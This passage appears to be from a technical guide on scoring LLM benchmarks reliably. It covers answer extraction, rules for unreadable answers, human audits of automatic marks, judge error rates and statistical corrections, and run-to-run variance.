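Here the loose extractor is clearly better. But with 400 responses that contain no answer, it would produce about 100 false passes, which would add ten points to the score. If no response contained a recognisable answer, the score would be about 25%. This may be what happened with GPT-OSS on RedSage-Bench, where exact match gave 0.1% and the regular expression gave 25.5%. The model's later score of 84.7% suggests that the extra 25 points came mostly from stray letters rather than better parsing.

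To measure this trade-off, a person has to read a sample of stored outputs. The reader should write down the model's final answer, or "none", without seeing the answer key or the extractor's result. The evaluator then counts how often the extractor missed an answer, how often it returned a different one, and how often it returned one where the reader found none.

The sample should cover every model and task. For a cascade, it should also cover every rule, so the harness has to log which rule produced each answer. If the last rule applies to 3% of responses and gets a third of them wrong, it adds only one percentage point to the overall error rate, but the evaluator would still do better to drop that rule and treat those responses as invalid.

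The sample size limits how precisely a manual check can estimate the error rate. If a reader checks 500 responses and finds five wrong extractions, the estimated error rate is 1.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4% to 2.3%. Berriche and colleagues checked 80 random decisions by their judge and found no errors, which is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3.7%.

Random samples also contain few difficult cases. The team therefore sampled from the 1,733 calls in which the judge found no answer and the 50,456 multiple-choice calls in which its result differed from that of a regular expression. Two people read 120 of these responses, half from each group, and found the judge right in 113 cases (94.2%). In some of the seven errors, the judge credited an answer that the model had not committed to, and in the others it missed one that the model had. Because the team chose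 these cases for their difficulty, the 5.8% error rate does not apply to the judge's work as a whole, but the errors do show which responses a person should check first.

Once the extractor passes this check, the evaluator should stop changing its rules and use it to re-score every model, including those whose scores looked normal. Otherwise, the models with suspicious scores get a more generous extractor than the rest. Some responses will still contain no answer, and how to score them is a separate decision.

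## Deciding how unreadable answers count

Of the eight benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited, only the MMLU subset documents how responses without a readable answer count towards the score. The released code for CTI-Bench and AthenaBench leaves unreadable answers out of the total on some tasks, and the published scores for SECURE appear to follow the same rule.

### Five ways to count them

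On a test of 1,000 four-option questions, an extractor might find an answer in 900 responses, 720 of them correct, and no answer in the other 100.

| Rule | Score | What it measures | Which models it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 720 / 1,000 = 72.0% | how often this setup yields a right answer in readable form | models that follow the format |
| Exclude | 720 / 900 = 80.0% | accuracy on the questions with a readable answer | models that fail to answer mostly on hard questions |
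| Assign a random answer | (720 + 25) / 1,000 = 74.5% | accuracy if the model guessed whenever it gave no answer | models with many unreadable answers, relative to the first rule |
| Retry | 756 / 1,000 = 75.6%, if retries recover 50 answers and 36 are right | accuracy of the model with retries | models whose format varies between attempts |
| Report separately | 90.0% readable, 80.0% of those right | format and accuracy, as two results | neither kind, but there is no single ranking |

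If unreadable answers, including refusals, are excluded, a model that refuses to answer whenever its confidence is low will also score higher than an equally capable model that always guesses.

Replacing unreadable answers with random ones makes sense mainly in comparisons with log-probability scoring or constrained decoding, where every model has to pick an option and gets credit for lucky guesses. Instead of drawing random letters, an evaluator can add the expected credit, which is one point for every four unreadable answers when questions have four options. On CyberMetric, where Foundation-Sec left almost every response empty, this would have raised its score from 1.0% to 25.5%. Random draws would have moved that score by about two points from one run to the next. If a question has no fixed options, the chance of a lucky guess is close to zero, so the rule amounts to counting the answer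 as wrong.

Retries can hide a serious formatting problem. If each attempt independently has a 60% chance of being readable, three attempts produce at least one readable answer 94% of the time. Retries help less at temperature 0, because the model will mostly repeat its first failure. Some responses usually stay unreadable after every retry, so the evaluator still needs one of the other rules for those.

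### Separating readability from accuracy

The first two rules are linked by a simple identity. Let N be the number of questions sent, c the number of correct answers and u the number of unreadable ones, so that N − u answers are readable. Then

c / N = (N − u) / N × c / (N − u)

accuracy over all questions = parse rate × accuracy over readable answers

The identity is exact as long as at least one answer is readable, because N − u cancels. Any two of the three figures therefore give the third. Berriche and colleagues report both accuracies for the 2,500 multiple-choice questions in CTI-Bench, so dividing one by the other gives the parse rate. The last column below shows each model's score in their standard harness.

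| Model | Parse rate | Accuracy over readable answers | Accuracy over all questions | Standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 89.7% | 74.9% | 67.2% | 73.0% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 73.7% | 67.6% | 49.8% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.3 | 37.4% | 66.1% | 24.7% | 65.6% |
| Foundation-Sec | 84.5% | 32.9% | 27.8% | 56.4% |

Foundation-Sec scores three points higher than Llama-3.3 over all questions but 33 points lower over readable answers. Llama-3.3 lost most of its points because the extractor, which reads only the final line, couldn't find its answers. The extractor could parse far more of Foundation-Sec's answers, but most of those were wrong. An evaluator who saw only a single score of about 25% would not know whether to repair the format or look for a better model.

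### How far the missing answers could move the score

An evaluator can also ask what the model would have scored if every answer had been readable. At worst, all the unreadable answers were wrong, and at best they were all right. The score therefore lies between

c / N and (c + u) / N

The gap between these bounds is u / N, the share of unreadable answers. In the example above, the bounds are 72.0% and 82.0%. Accuracy over readable answers, 80.0% here, always lies between them. The bounds assume the existing marks are correct. They aren't a confidence interval, because they don't include uncertainty from the choice of questions.

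If model A has higher accuracy than model B over all questions, with unreadable answers counted as wrong, A stays ahead whatever the unreadable answers were, provided its lead is larger than B's share of them. A three-point lead over a model with 5% unreadable answers fails this test.

The most extreme case in the audit is Gemma-4 on CTI-Bench's root-cause task, in which a model reads a vulnerability description and names the category of flaw. The extractor found a category code in two of 1,000 outputs, and both codes were correct. Another 945 outputs contained text but no code. In one, the model repeated the number 262594 over and over.

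Two of Gemma-4's answers to the 1,000 questions were readable, and both were correct. CTI-Bench's released rule divides by the number of readable answers, which gives 100.0%. Dividing by all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%. These figures are the upper and lower bounds on the model's score, so the outputs provide almost no evidence of how well it can do the task. Treating the two readable answers as a random sample would not help much, since the 95% confidence interval for two correct answers out of two runs from about 34% to 100%. In the standard harness, the model scored 70.9%.

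The rule also affects comparisons between tasks. In the standard harness, Gemma-4 scored slightly higher on SecEval (78.3%) than on this task. Under the released rules, it scores 100.0% on this task and 9.5% on SecEval, which counts every question, so a reader comparing the two percentages would think the model was far better at finding root causes.

AthenaBench has a similar problem with a different kind of score. One of its tasks asks for a CVSS vector, which corresponds to a severity score from 0 to 10, and measures how far that severity is from the true one. If MAD is the mean absolute deviation, the task's score is

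100 × max(0, 1 − MAD / 7.7)

The released code leaves unreadable vectors out of the mean. Berriche and colleagues re-scored the same outputs and gave each unreadable vector a deviation of 10, the largest possible. This lowered the scores of nine of the ten models, by a median of 55.9 points among those nine. Gemma-4's score fell from 85.4% to 0.0%.

Giving an unreadable vector a deviation of 10 is harsher than giving it no credit. Suppose half of a model's vectors are unreadable and the rest are off by 1.0 on average. The released rule, which excludes the unreadable half, gives 87.0%. Giving that half no credit would lower the score to 43.5%. Giving each unreadable vector a deviation of 10 raises the mean deviation to 5.5 and lowers the score to 28.6%. When a vulnerability's true severity is 5, for example, a readable answer can be off by at most 5. The 55.9 points therefore overstate what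 the models would have lost if unreadable vectors had earned no credit. Gemma-4 later scored 87.8% in the standard harness, so its score with exclusions was a much better guide to its ability than the zero.

### When models lose different questions

The audit allows a rough check of whether exclusion is the better rule. It lists 19 combinations of model and task for which accuracy over readable answers and accuracy over all questions differed by more than five points, and gives the later score from the standard harness for each. Accuracy over readable answers was closer to that later score in all 19. It was within seven points in 12 of them, but off by more than 20 points in the other seven, usually because it was too low. The standard harness changed several settings at once, so missing answers may not explain all of these gaps. Still, an evaluator with only the original outputs could not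 have known which seven to distrust.

Excluding unreadable answers works well if the readable ones are a fair sample of all the answers, but often they aren't. Hard questions lead to longer reasoning, which is more likely to hit the token limit, so exclusion can remove mostly questions the model would have got wrong.

Excluding unreadable answers and counting them as wrong can both give equally good models different scores. Suppose two models would each get 450 of 500 easy questions and 250 of 500 hard ones right, or 70% overall, if all their answers were readable. The first model's answers are all readable, but the second runs out of tokens on a random 300 of the hard questions. Its readable answers include 450 correct easy ones and 100 correct hard ones. Excluding the missing answers gives it 550 / 700 = 78.6%, while counting them as wrong gives it 550 / 1,000 = 55.0%.

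An evaluator can compare the two models on the 700 questions for which both gave a readable answer. They tie at 78.6%, but this set of questions is easier than the full benchmark, and the score no longer describes the whole. The method becomes impractical with many models because one bad run can remove nearly every question. Including Gemma-4 in a comparison on CTI-Bench's root-cause task, for example, would leave at most two. The evaluator can also check how the other models did on the questions for which one model gave no readable answer. If they did much worse on those questions than on the rest, excluding them is probably inflating that model's score.

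The exclusions were uneven in one medical benchmark. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models assess the risk of bias in clinical trials under the rules of Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence. The part with the strictest rules has 626 items from 201 trials, and each item concerns one outcome of a trial. The software retried malformed outputs, and the scores use only the responses it could parse.

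The number of items behind the scores still differs by model. At five judgments per item, the totals Huang and colleagues report come to about 554 items for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 626 for GPT 5.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest score and the most missing items. Its whole chain of judgments followed the rules in 45.13% of cases, compared with 38.40% for Gemini 3 Flash, which has about 625 items.

The 72 items missing for Gemini 3.1 Pro can't explain all of its lead over Gemini 3 Flash. Its rate of 45.13% on 554 items is 250 consistent items, so its score on all 626 would be between 39.9%, if it failed every missing item, and 51.4%, if it passed them all. Gemini 3 Flash, with 240 consistent items and one missing, could have reached 38.5% at most. The lead could therefore be as small as 1.4 points instead of the reported 6.7. Exclusions can't explain Llama 3.3 70B's score of 0.00% on about 625 items.

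### Whether format is part of the ability

So far the aim has been to estimate a model's knowledge despite its unreadable answers. That aim is wrong for tests in which producing the right format is part of the task.

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from text into JSON. Each question came with a schema specifying the fields and data types the answer must have. The main measure is the share of values that exactly match the correct ones. If a response isn't valid JSON or breaks the schema, all its content scores become zero, even if every fact in it is correct.

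The case for this rule is that companies use models to turn invoices or medical records into database entries, and a program that reads a date from one field can't use a correct date in a paragraph. Giving credit for such an answer would overstate how much of the work the model can do unattended. The models also received the schema in advance, so they didn't have to guess the format.

The rule for counting unreadable answers can change which model looks better. GPT-5.4 followed the schema on 99.3% of records and got 79.8% of values right, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview followed it on 93.9% and got 77.3% right. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the accuracy among valid responses, which is 80.4% for GPT-5.4 and 82.3% for Gemini. GPT-5.4 is therefore the better choice for a system that can't repair bad output. Gemini might be better if a retry or constrained decoding could fix the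 format, unless the records it failed on were unusually hard.

Berriche and colleagues take the opposite approach. Because none of their eight benchmarks was designed to test format, they score each response by its meaning and ignore superficial differences in form. A security analyst who asks which flaw a program has can read the answer wherever it appears in the response. Format failures are also often easy to fix, as the reworded CyberMetric prompt showed, while missing knowledge is not. They still count a response as wrong if it contains no answer, and they accept that a benchmark meant to test format would need a different policy.

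These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams measure different things. But a score can mislead someone who uses it for a purpose it wasn't designed for. For example, a company that wants to send flaw codes straight into a ticketing system could choose the wrong model if it relied on the audit's standard scores, because a model can earn full marks on the audit without ever putting the code where the software expects it.

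Evaluators who report format and content separately don't have to decide in advance how unreadable answers count. *WORTH Benchmark* (Zou and Xu, 2026) did this in a pilot where models read two Chinese mystery stories, picked out the key clues and named the people involved in a killing. Each answer had to be a JSON object with seven fields. Only 47 of the 70 runs followed the format completely, but the team could read the choices in 67 and scored those. Scoring the other 20 readable runs as zero would have discarded more than a quarter of a very small data set.

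The averages exclude the three remaining runs. Counting them as zero would have been a poor substitute here, because the test deducts points for naming innocent characters, and 28 of the 37 scored runs on the second story fell below zero. Kimi K3 averaged −8.00 over its four valid runs. Counting its invalid fifth run as zero would have raised that average to −6.40, level with GLM-5.3.

Format and content can be hard to separate, as in two of those three runs. Both outputs were valid JSON, but they cited sentences 146 and 207 of a story with only 134. Zou and Xu treat this as an invalid response. Calling it a wrong answer would be just as reasonable, because the model cited evidence that doesn't exist.

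### Choosing a rule and publishing the counts

The evaluator should choose the rule before seeing the scores, based on how people will use the result:

- If a program will read the output, count every invalid response as wrong and allow only as many retries as the real system would.
- If the test is about knowledge or reasoning, repair the format first and score the meaning. Then count responses that still contain no answer as wrong, and give the accuracy over readable answers next to that score.
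- If the harness or the judge caused the failure, rerun the question, or exclude it if that is impossible.
- If the comparison includes a method that forces a choice, add the credit expected from guessing.
- If wrong answers lose points, don't let an invalid response earn more than a wrong one would. In a small pilot it is usually better to report format and content separately.

The second rule sometimes gives a score well below what the model could do, as it did for Gemma-4. It is still the safer default for a headline figure, because the score can't rise when a model answers fewer questions. If the share of unreadable answers is large, the evaluator should re-examine the outputs before comparing models.

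Whichever rule the evaluator picks, the report should give four counts for each model and task: questions sent, answers readable on the first attempt, answers readable after any retries, and correct answers. It should list refusals and excluded questions separately, with the reason for each exclusion. For Gemma-4 on the root-cause task, the entry would be 1,000 sent, 2 readable and 2 correct. A reader could then see that neither 100.0% (2 of 2 readable answers) nor 0.2% (2 of 1,000 questions) is a usable estimate of the model's ability.

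## Auditing passes and failures by hand

After the evaluator has dealt with unreadable answers, the remaining marks may still be wrong. The most direct check is to have people re-mark a sample of responses, which also lets the evaluator estimate the correct score.

### Choosing the responses and the readers

It is best to sample passes and failures separately. If a model scores 95%, a random sample of 100 responses contains only about five failures, too few to show how often the scorer fails right answers. An evaluator can draw 100 of each instead, but then has to weight the two groups by their real sizes:

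corrected accuracy = raw score × share of sampled passes that are right + (1 − raw score) × share of sampled failures that are right

Suppose the raw score is 80%, and readers find that 90 of 100 sampled passes and 5 of 100 sampled failures are correct answers. The corrected accuracy is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 73%. Counting the correct answers in the sample without weights would give 47.5%, which is not a valid estimate of accuracy because passes make up half the sample but 80% of the benchmark results.

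In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) followed such a procedure on tau2-bench, a test in which a model acts as a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop and can change records in a database. Im ran 2,160 episodes, each covering one customer's request, and drew 120 for human review. Im balanced the sample across the two domains, the test conditions and the ways the automatic scorers disagreed, and weighted each sampled episode so that the 120 could represent all 2,160.

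Here, too, readers should not see the automatic mark, because someone who sees "correct" next to an answer may look for reasons to agree. Im's two readers saw the company's policy, the conversation and every change to the database, but not the model's name, the automatic verdicts or the benchmark's answer key. Hiding the key lets readers notice when it is wrong, but they must be able to judge the answer themselves. Where that is too hard, they can record a first judgment without the key and a second one with it.

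At least two people should read each response independently, because their disagreements show how clear the marking rule is. Cohen's kappa, which the cybersecurity audit used to compare two judges, corrects their agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the readers would agree if each gave the same number of passes at random. Im's readers agreed on whether the agent handled the request correctly in 84.2% of episodes, with a kappa of 0.69. They agreed on whether it followed the policy in only 65.0%. After meeting to settle the criterion, they judged the policy question again and agreed in 74.2%. Kappa was still only 0.31, because both readers now answered "compliant" more often and would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance. It is hard to hold an automatic scorer to a standard that two careful readers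 don't share, and Im draws no conclusion about which scorer judges policy best.

The readers then resolve their disagreements and record their reasons. In Im's study, the readers disagreed on at least one label in 62 of the 120 episodes. Im kept the original labels and repeated the main comparisons using only those on which the readers had initially agreed. The conclusions about task correctness held. Im was one of the two readers and the other worked at the same organisation, so an outside reader would have made the audit stronger.

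### Two error rates that are easy to confuse

*VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu et al., 2026) includes one of the larger audits of this kind. The benchmark has 300 questions about tiny details in crowded images, such as the title of one book on a full shelf. The scorer first compares the answer with the reference text. If they don't match, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro uses the image, question, reference and response to judge whether the answer is still correct. Three human reviewers marked all 1,800 responses from six runs of the benchmark.

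| | Reviewers: right | Reviewers: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scorer: pass** | 790 | 61 | 851 |
| **Scorer: fail** | 3 | 946 | 949 |
| **Total** | 793 | 1,007 | 1,800 |

The scorer and the reviewers agreed on 96.4% of responses, with a kappa of 0.93, but 61 of the scorer's 64 errors were false passes. As a result, the scorer's accuracy figure is 851 / 1,800 = 47.28%, while the reviewers' is 793 / 1,800 = 44.06%. In one false pass, the scorer accepted "A Hello Kitty doll" when the reference answer was "Cat". In one of the three false failures, the model read four characters on a painted ingot, but the reference listed only the first two.

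The 61 false passes give two different error rates:

- the share of passes that are wrong: 61 / 851 = 7.2%
- the share of wrong answers that pass: 61 / 1,007 = 6.1%

To judge how far to trust a passed answer, a reader needs the share of passes that are wrong. An evaluator correcting other scores needs the share of wrong answers that pass, which is a property of the scorer. The two rates are close here only because the scorer passed about as many answers as the models got wrong, and they differ more when the audit is split by run. Readers can work out the counts from the published accuracies and agreement rates.

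| Run | Accuracy, scorer | Accuracy, reviewers | False passes | Share of passes that are wrong | Share of wrong answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 33.3% | 28.7% | 14 | 14.0% | 6.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 38.0% | 34.0% | 12 | 10.5% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.0% | 43.0% | 12 | 8.5% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.0% | 53.3% | 11 | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, main run | 55.3% | 52.3% | 9 | 5.4% | 6.3% |
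| Gemini 3.1 Pro, extra run | 53.0% | 53.0% | 3 | 1.9% | 2.1% |

In the first five rows, between 6% and 8% of each model's wrong answers pass. But the share of passes that are wrong falls from 14.0% to 5.4%, mainly because the stronger models give fewer wrong answers. An evaluator who measured that share on a strong model and applied it to a weak one would underestimate how many of the weak model's passes are wrong. Papers call either rate "the false-positive rate", so a report should always state the denominator.

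Chen and colleagues don't say whether the three reviewers could see the automatic marks or how often they agreed. If the reviewers did see the marks, the true number of errors could be higher than 64.

### Why an audit of failures alone can only raise a score

People who doubt a score tend to start with the failures, because developers have a reason to complain about right answers marked wrong but not about undeserved passes. An audit of failures alone can raise the score but never lower it. On VisualNeedle, reading all 949 failures and none of the passes would have uncovered the three false failures and raised the score from 47.28% to 47.44%. Those corrections would be accurate, but they would move the score further from the reviewers' 44.06%.

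Automatic repairs can have the same bias. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested six models on 41 questions about a folder of financial documents. The scorer passed an answer if it contained the expected text, a listed alternative, or a number close enough to the expected one. It failed some correct answers because their dates or amounts were in unlisted forms. Sánchez added the missing forms and re-scored the stored answers. This changed 46 marks, all from wrong to right, and raised the score across all runs by about three points. As Sánchez points out, we can't infer anything about the original scorer from the fact that every change was in this direction, because a rule that only accepts more answers can't turn a pass into a failure. Accepting more forms could also let more wrong answers pass.

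The VisualNeedle scorer calls the judge only when the text comparison has failed, so the judge can add passes but never remove them. Most of the 61 false passes presumably came from the judge.

### Correcting scores that nobody has read

The weighted formula corrects the score of the responses from which the readers drew their sample. Often an evaluator wants to go further and correct a new model's score without another round of reading. For that, let p be the raw score, θ the true accuracy, a the share of right answers that pass and b the share of wrong answers that pass. Passes come from both groups, so

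p = aθ + b(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − b) / (a − b)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. In statistical terms, *a* is the sensitivity and 1 − *b* is the specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation in those terms.

In the VisualNeedle audit, a = 790 / 793 = 0.9962 and b = 61 / 1,007 = 0.0606, so

θ = (0.4728 − 0.0606) / (0.9962 − 0.0606) = 0.4122 / 0.9356 = 44.06%

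The result has to match the reviewers' figure because both rates come from the same 1,800 responses, so the match confirms the algebra but doesn't test the method.

A fairer test leaves one run out, estimates the error rates from the other five, and uses them to correct the score of the run left out. For Doubao-Seed-1.8, this lowers the raw score from 33.3% to 29.3%, close to the reviewers' 28.7%. For the extra Gemini 3.1 Pro run, it lowers the score from 53.0% to 49.6%, although the reviewers' figure was 53.0%. The correction added an error of more than three points, even though the questions were the same and another run of the same model was used to estimate the rates. Based on the other five runs, we would expect about nine false passes in that run, but the reviewers found three, a difference that may be partly due to chance.

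The method therefore depends on the error rates staying the same across sets of responses, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge invariance. If this holds, the raw ranking of two models is correct and the gap between them is only slightly too small, because, by the formula, the raw gap is (a − b) times the true gap. If the judge is more lenient towards one model's style, the ranking can be wrong.

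A second mistake is to compute a or b directly from separate samples of passes and failures. The evaluator has to scale the counts up to the full benchmark first. In the earlier example, with a raw score of 80%, the readers saw 105 wrong answers, of which 10 had passed, giving an unscaled b of 9.5%. But in 1,000 responses there would be 800 passes, 80 of them wrong, and 200 failures, 190 of them wrong, so the correct value of b is 80 / 270 = 29.6%.

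#### When the correction breaks down

The estimator divides by a − b, which measures how well the scorer separates right answers from wrong ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the estimator assumes a is larger than b, meaning the judge does better than guessing. But a judge can meet that condition and still be useless for correction.

In Im's study, for example, the main judge was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which read the conversations without an answer key or the policy. Im reports that the judge wrongly passed 39.9% of all episodes and wrongly failed 1.8%. According to the human labels, 56.8% of episodes were right and 43.2% were wrong. The judge therefore passed about 97% of the right episodes and about 92% of the wrong ones, so the difference a − b is only about 0.045. If the raw score rose by one point, which could easily happen by chance, the corrected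 score would rise by about 22 points.

In the extreme case, a judge flags no failures at all, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports for one batch of conversations with a transaction agent. Without human labels, no formula can show whether the agent made no mistakes or the judge missed them all.

The error rates are estimates, and small audits leave them very uncertain. If VisualNeedle's reviewers had read only 100 wrong answers and found that six had passed, the 95% confidence interval for b would run from about 2.8% to 12.5%. Even if every right answer passed, the corrected score could be anywhere from 39.7% to 45.8%.

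*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) carries this uncertainty through to the result. GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers as similar or not, and people labelled 164 pairs as a check. The interval is the middle 95% of results from 10,000 repetitions, each of which involved redrawing the papers at random, redrawing the judge's two error rates within their sampling error, and applying the formula. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval and a way to narrow it by choosing which responses to label.

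There is also an estimator that avoids the division. It starts from the accuracy in the human-marked sample and adjusts it by how much the judge's score differs between that sample and the full set:

estimate = human accuracy in the sample + λ × (judge's score on the full set − judge's score on the sample)

The factor λ controls how much weight the judge gets. Suppose people mark 44% of a sample right, while the judge passes 47% of the sample and 49% of the full set. With λ = 1, the estimate is 46%. If the judge is uninformative, λ shrinks towards zero and the estimate stays close to the human figure. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a version of this called PPI++. PPI++ is the safer choice when people can mark some responses from every model in the comparison. Reusing one set of error rates saves that work but requires judge invariance.

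### What a clean sample rules out

Some audits find no errors. Sánchez sampled 84 answers under a plan fixed in advance and reviewed them without seeing the model, the test condition or the automatic verdict. The sample included 25 passes that a second automatic check had also accepted, and Sánchez confirmed all 25. Sánchez concludes that the audit shows no sign of a large problem with false passes, but adds that a false-pass rate of up to roughly 13% would still be consistent with the result.

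The paper doesn't show the calculation, but it is short. If a share r of such passes were wrong, the chance of drawing 25 right ones in a row would be

(1 − r)^25

At r = 5%, that chance is 28%, so a clean sample would be unremarkable. To find the highest plausible rate, set the chance to 2.5%, the amount that a two-sided 95% interval leaves in each tail:

r = 1 − 0.025^(1/25) = 13.7%

Wilson's formula, a common approximation that Sánchez uses elsewhere in the paper, gives 13.3%. A one-sided 95% limit sets the chance to 5% instead and gives 11.3%. The 3.7% quoted earlier for the cybersecurity judge is also a one-sided limit.

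These 25 answers represented a pool of 748, so about 100 wrong passes could have gone undetected. The limit also covers only passes that the second check had accepted, which are likely to be the easier cases. Dividing three by the sample size gives a quick estimate of the one-sided limit, accurate here to within about a percentage point. An evaluator who wants to rule out a false-pass rate above 1% therefore needs to audit about 300 passes and find no errors.

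The second check had flagged some failures to be changed to passes. Sánchez rejected 4 of the 34 changes reviewed, each time because the check had been too lenient. Two questions also turned out to be faulty when compared with their source documents.

The answer key for a third question required a detail the question never asked for. Models from three companies happened to mention it and got all 12 passes on that question, while models from the other three companies got none. Reading a sample of 25 passes would not have exposed this flaw, because all 12 answers could have been right. To find it, an auditor would have to read the failures too and compare the marks question by question.

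### An audit of tool-calling benchmarks

Marking is harder when the model has to carry out a task rather than answer a question. In a tool-calling benchmark, the model uses software functions to look up records, change bookings or edit files. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, compared the official marks on four such benchmarks with the judgment of three expert readers. They ran one model on each benchmark and found 92 disagreements in 496 tasks.

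| Benchmark | How it marks | Tasks reviewed | Disagreements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, retail (tau2-bench) | final database and text checks | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge compares claims | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | function calls and simulator state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge reads the actions and the answer | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |

The fixed rules often required too exact a match. BFCL, for example, compares the final state of a simulated system with an expected state, and the readers found failures caused by a difference in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request. The LLM judges accepted claims of success that the record didn't support, or graded the final answer without checking what the model had done.

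Two cases from τ²-Bench show that an automated rule can fail a correct answer or pass an incorrect one. In the first, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly adds $402 and $306 and answers $708. The benchmark fails the agent because its rule requires the text "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights. In the second, a customer wants to return two orders, and the agent transfers the conversation to a human without starting the returns. The agent passes because the benchmark's expected result is an unchanged database.

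Vaghasiya and colleagues don't say how they chose the tasks they reviewed, so it is unclear how far the 18.5% overall error rate applies beyond them. They say that annotators inspected each "flagged" instance, but not what led to a flag. If suspicious marks were more likely to be reviewed, the rate is too high for the benchmarks as a whole. Selection is probably not an issue for LiveMCPBench, since the 95 reviewed tasks match the size of a full run, but it could matter a lot for BFCL. The flight example adds to the doubt about selection, because the team says it audited τ²-Bench's retail tasks and flights belong to the airline tasks.

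A disagreement rate also doesn't show whether the score is too high or too low. The team reports the direction of every disagreement only for τ²-Bench, where eight were false failures and three were false passes. Correcting these raises the official score by (8 − 3) / 112, or 4.5 points. On LiveMCPBench, the 29 errors could leave the score unchanged or move it by up to 30 points.

Annotators spent 89 hours on the review, or about 11 minutes per task. That is practical for a few hundred tasks, but not for every run of every model.

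### How much a score varies between runs

Vaghasiya and colleagues also ran the same LiveMCPBench setup 23 times. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 18 tasks out of 95. The mean was 69.4% and the standard deviation was 5.4 percentage points.

The standard deviation is more useful than the range, because the range tends to grow as runs are added. With a standard deviation of 5.4 points, two single runs of the same setup differ by more than 7.6 points about a third of the time. A five-point lead from one run of each model is therefore weak evidence that one model is better. Averaging about 30 runs would reduce the standard error to one point.

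The variation between runs is about as large as it could be if the tasks vary independently. The standard deviation would be 4.7 points if each task passed at random with the same 69.4% chance, and much smaller if most tasks passed every time or failed every time. So either many of the 95 pass/fail results change from run to run, or something within a run affects many tasks together.

These runs can vary in how the agent acts, in the new marking criteria a language model writes for each task, and in how a language model applies those criteria. The 18.9-point range therefore doesn't measure the judge alone. To isolate the judge, an evaluator has to re-score the same saved records repeatedly, first with fixed criteria and then with new ones.

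Im asked a judge for two verdicts on each of the 2,160 saved episodes, and the verdicts matched 98.2% of the time. LiveMCPBench's default judge is the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, which suggests that most of the variation on LiveMCPBench comes from the agent and the changing criteria rather than the judge. This is only a guess, because the tasks and instructions differ.

These consistent verdicts can still be wrong, just as a faulty pipeline can repeat the same error on every run. A majority vote over ten verdicts from Im's judge would have removed almost none of its errors.

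### When a language model can replace the readers

The evidence so far supports using LLM judges on narrow tasks. The VisualNeedle scorer had a reference answer and a short response to grade, and it separated right from wrong answers well (a − b = 0.94). Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged its own answers in that study, and Chen and colleagues found no clear sign that it favoured them, though they had only two runs to check. In Im's study, the judge graded a long conversation without a reference answer, and a − b was 0.045.

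A stronger judge catches more errors, but not reliably. In 11 of the 120 episodes that people labelled, the agent made a change to the database that violated the policy, such as cancelling a reservation that didn't qualify for cancellation. GPT-4.1 mini passed all 11, and still passed 10 when it received the full conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol passed six. When Im also gave Sol the policy document, it caught all 11 but failed 40 of the 55 episodes in which the agent had done everything right.

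A rule that doesn't use a language model did better on these cases. It checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one occurred. The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes and failed only two of the 55 correct episodes. It doesn't check whether a change has the right content, and it missed 25 episodes in which the agent made an expected change incorrectly or at the wrong time. It makes sense to check facts in the database where possible and use the judge only for questions that require reading.

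The order of the steps also affects which errors remain. In Tool-Veritas, a benchmark by Vaghasiya and colleagues, fixed checks on the outcome come first, and the judge can't overturn a failed check. Its results differed from those of expert readers in 19 of 420 evaluations, all of them false failures. VisualNeedle lets the judge overturn failures, and its errors are nearly all false passes. The Tool-Veritas figures come from the team that built it, and the two benchmarks use different tasks, but the pattern is what one would expect from the two designs.

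Which error matters more depends on the benchmark's purpose. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, in which a group of language models decides whether each response is unsafe. Ghosh and colleagues designed this evaluator to miss as few unsafe responses as possible, accepting that it wrongly flags many safe ones. Its errors were the largest source of uncertainty they observed in the scores. Most grades depend on the ratio of a system's rate of unsafe responses to a reference system's rate, and they argue that the bias has less effect on grades because it affects both rates.

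Adding the same error to both rates pulls their ratio towards 1, which weakens that argument. Suppose 0.5% of the reference system's responses and 2% of another system's are unsafe. The ratio is 4, which is graded "Poor". If the evaluator flags every unsafe response but also 3% of the safe ones, the measured rates are about 3.5% and 4.9%. The ratio falls to 1.4 and the grade becomes "Good".

An LLM judge can reasonably do most of the marking if people have measured how often it passes wrong answers and fails right ones on the same kind of task, and if both rates are similar for all the models being compared. The smaller the gap between the models, the more similar the rates need to be. If two models each get half the questions right, and the judge passes 2% of one model's wrong answers and 8% of the other's, the second model gains an undeserved lead of three points. That judge could still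 separate models that are 20 points apart, but people would have to read the answers to settle a two-point lead. People should also read a new sample of answers whenever the judge, its instructions or the type of model changes, because the old error rates may no longer apply.

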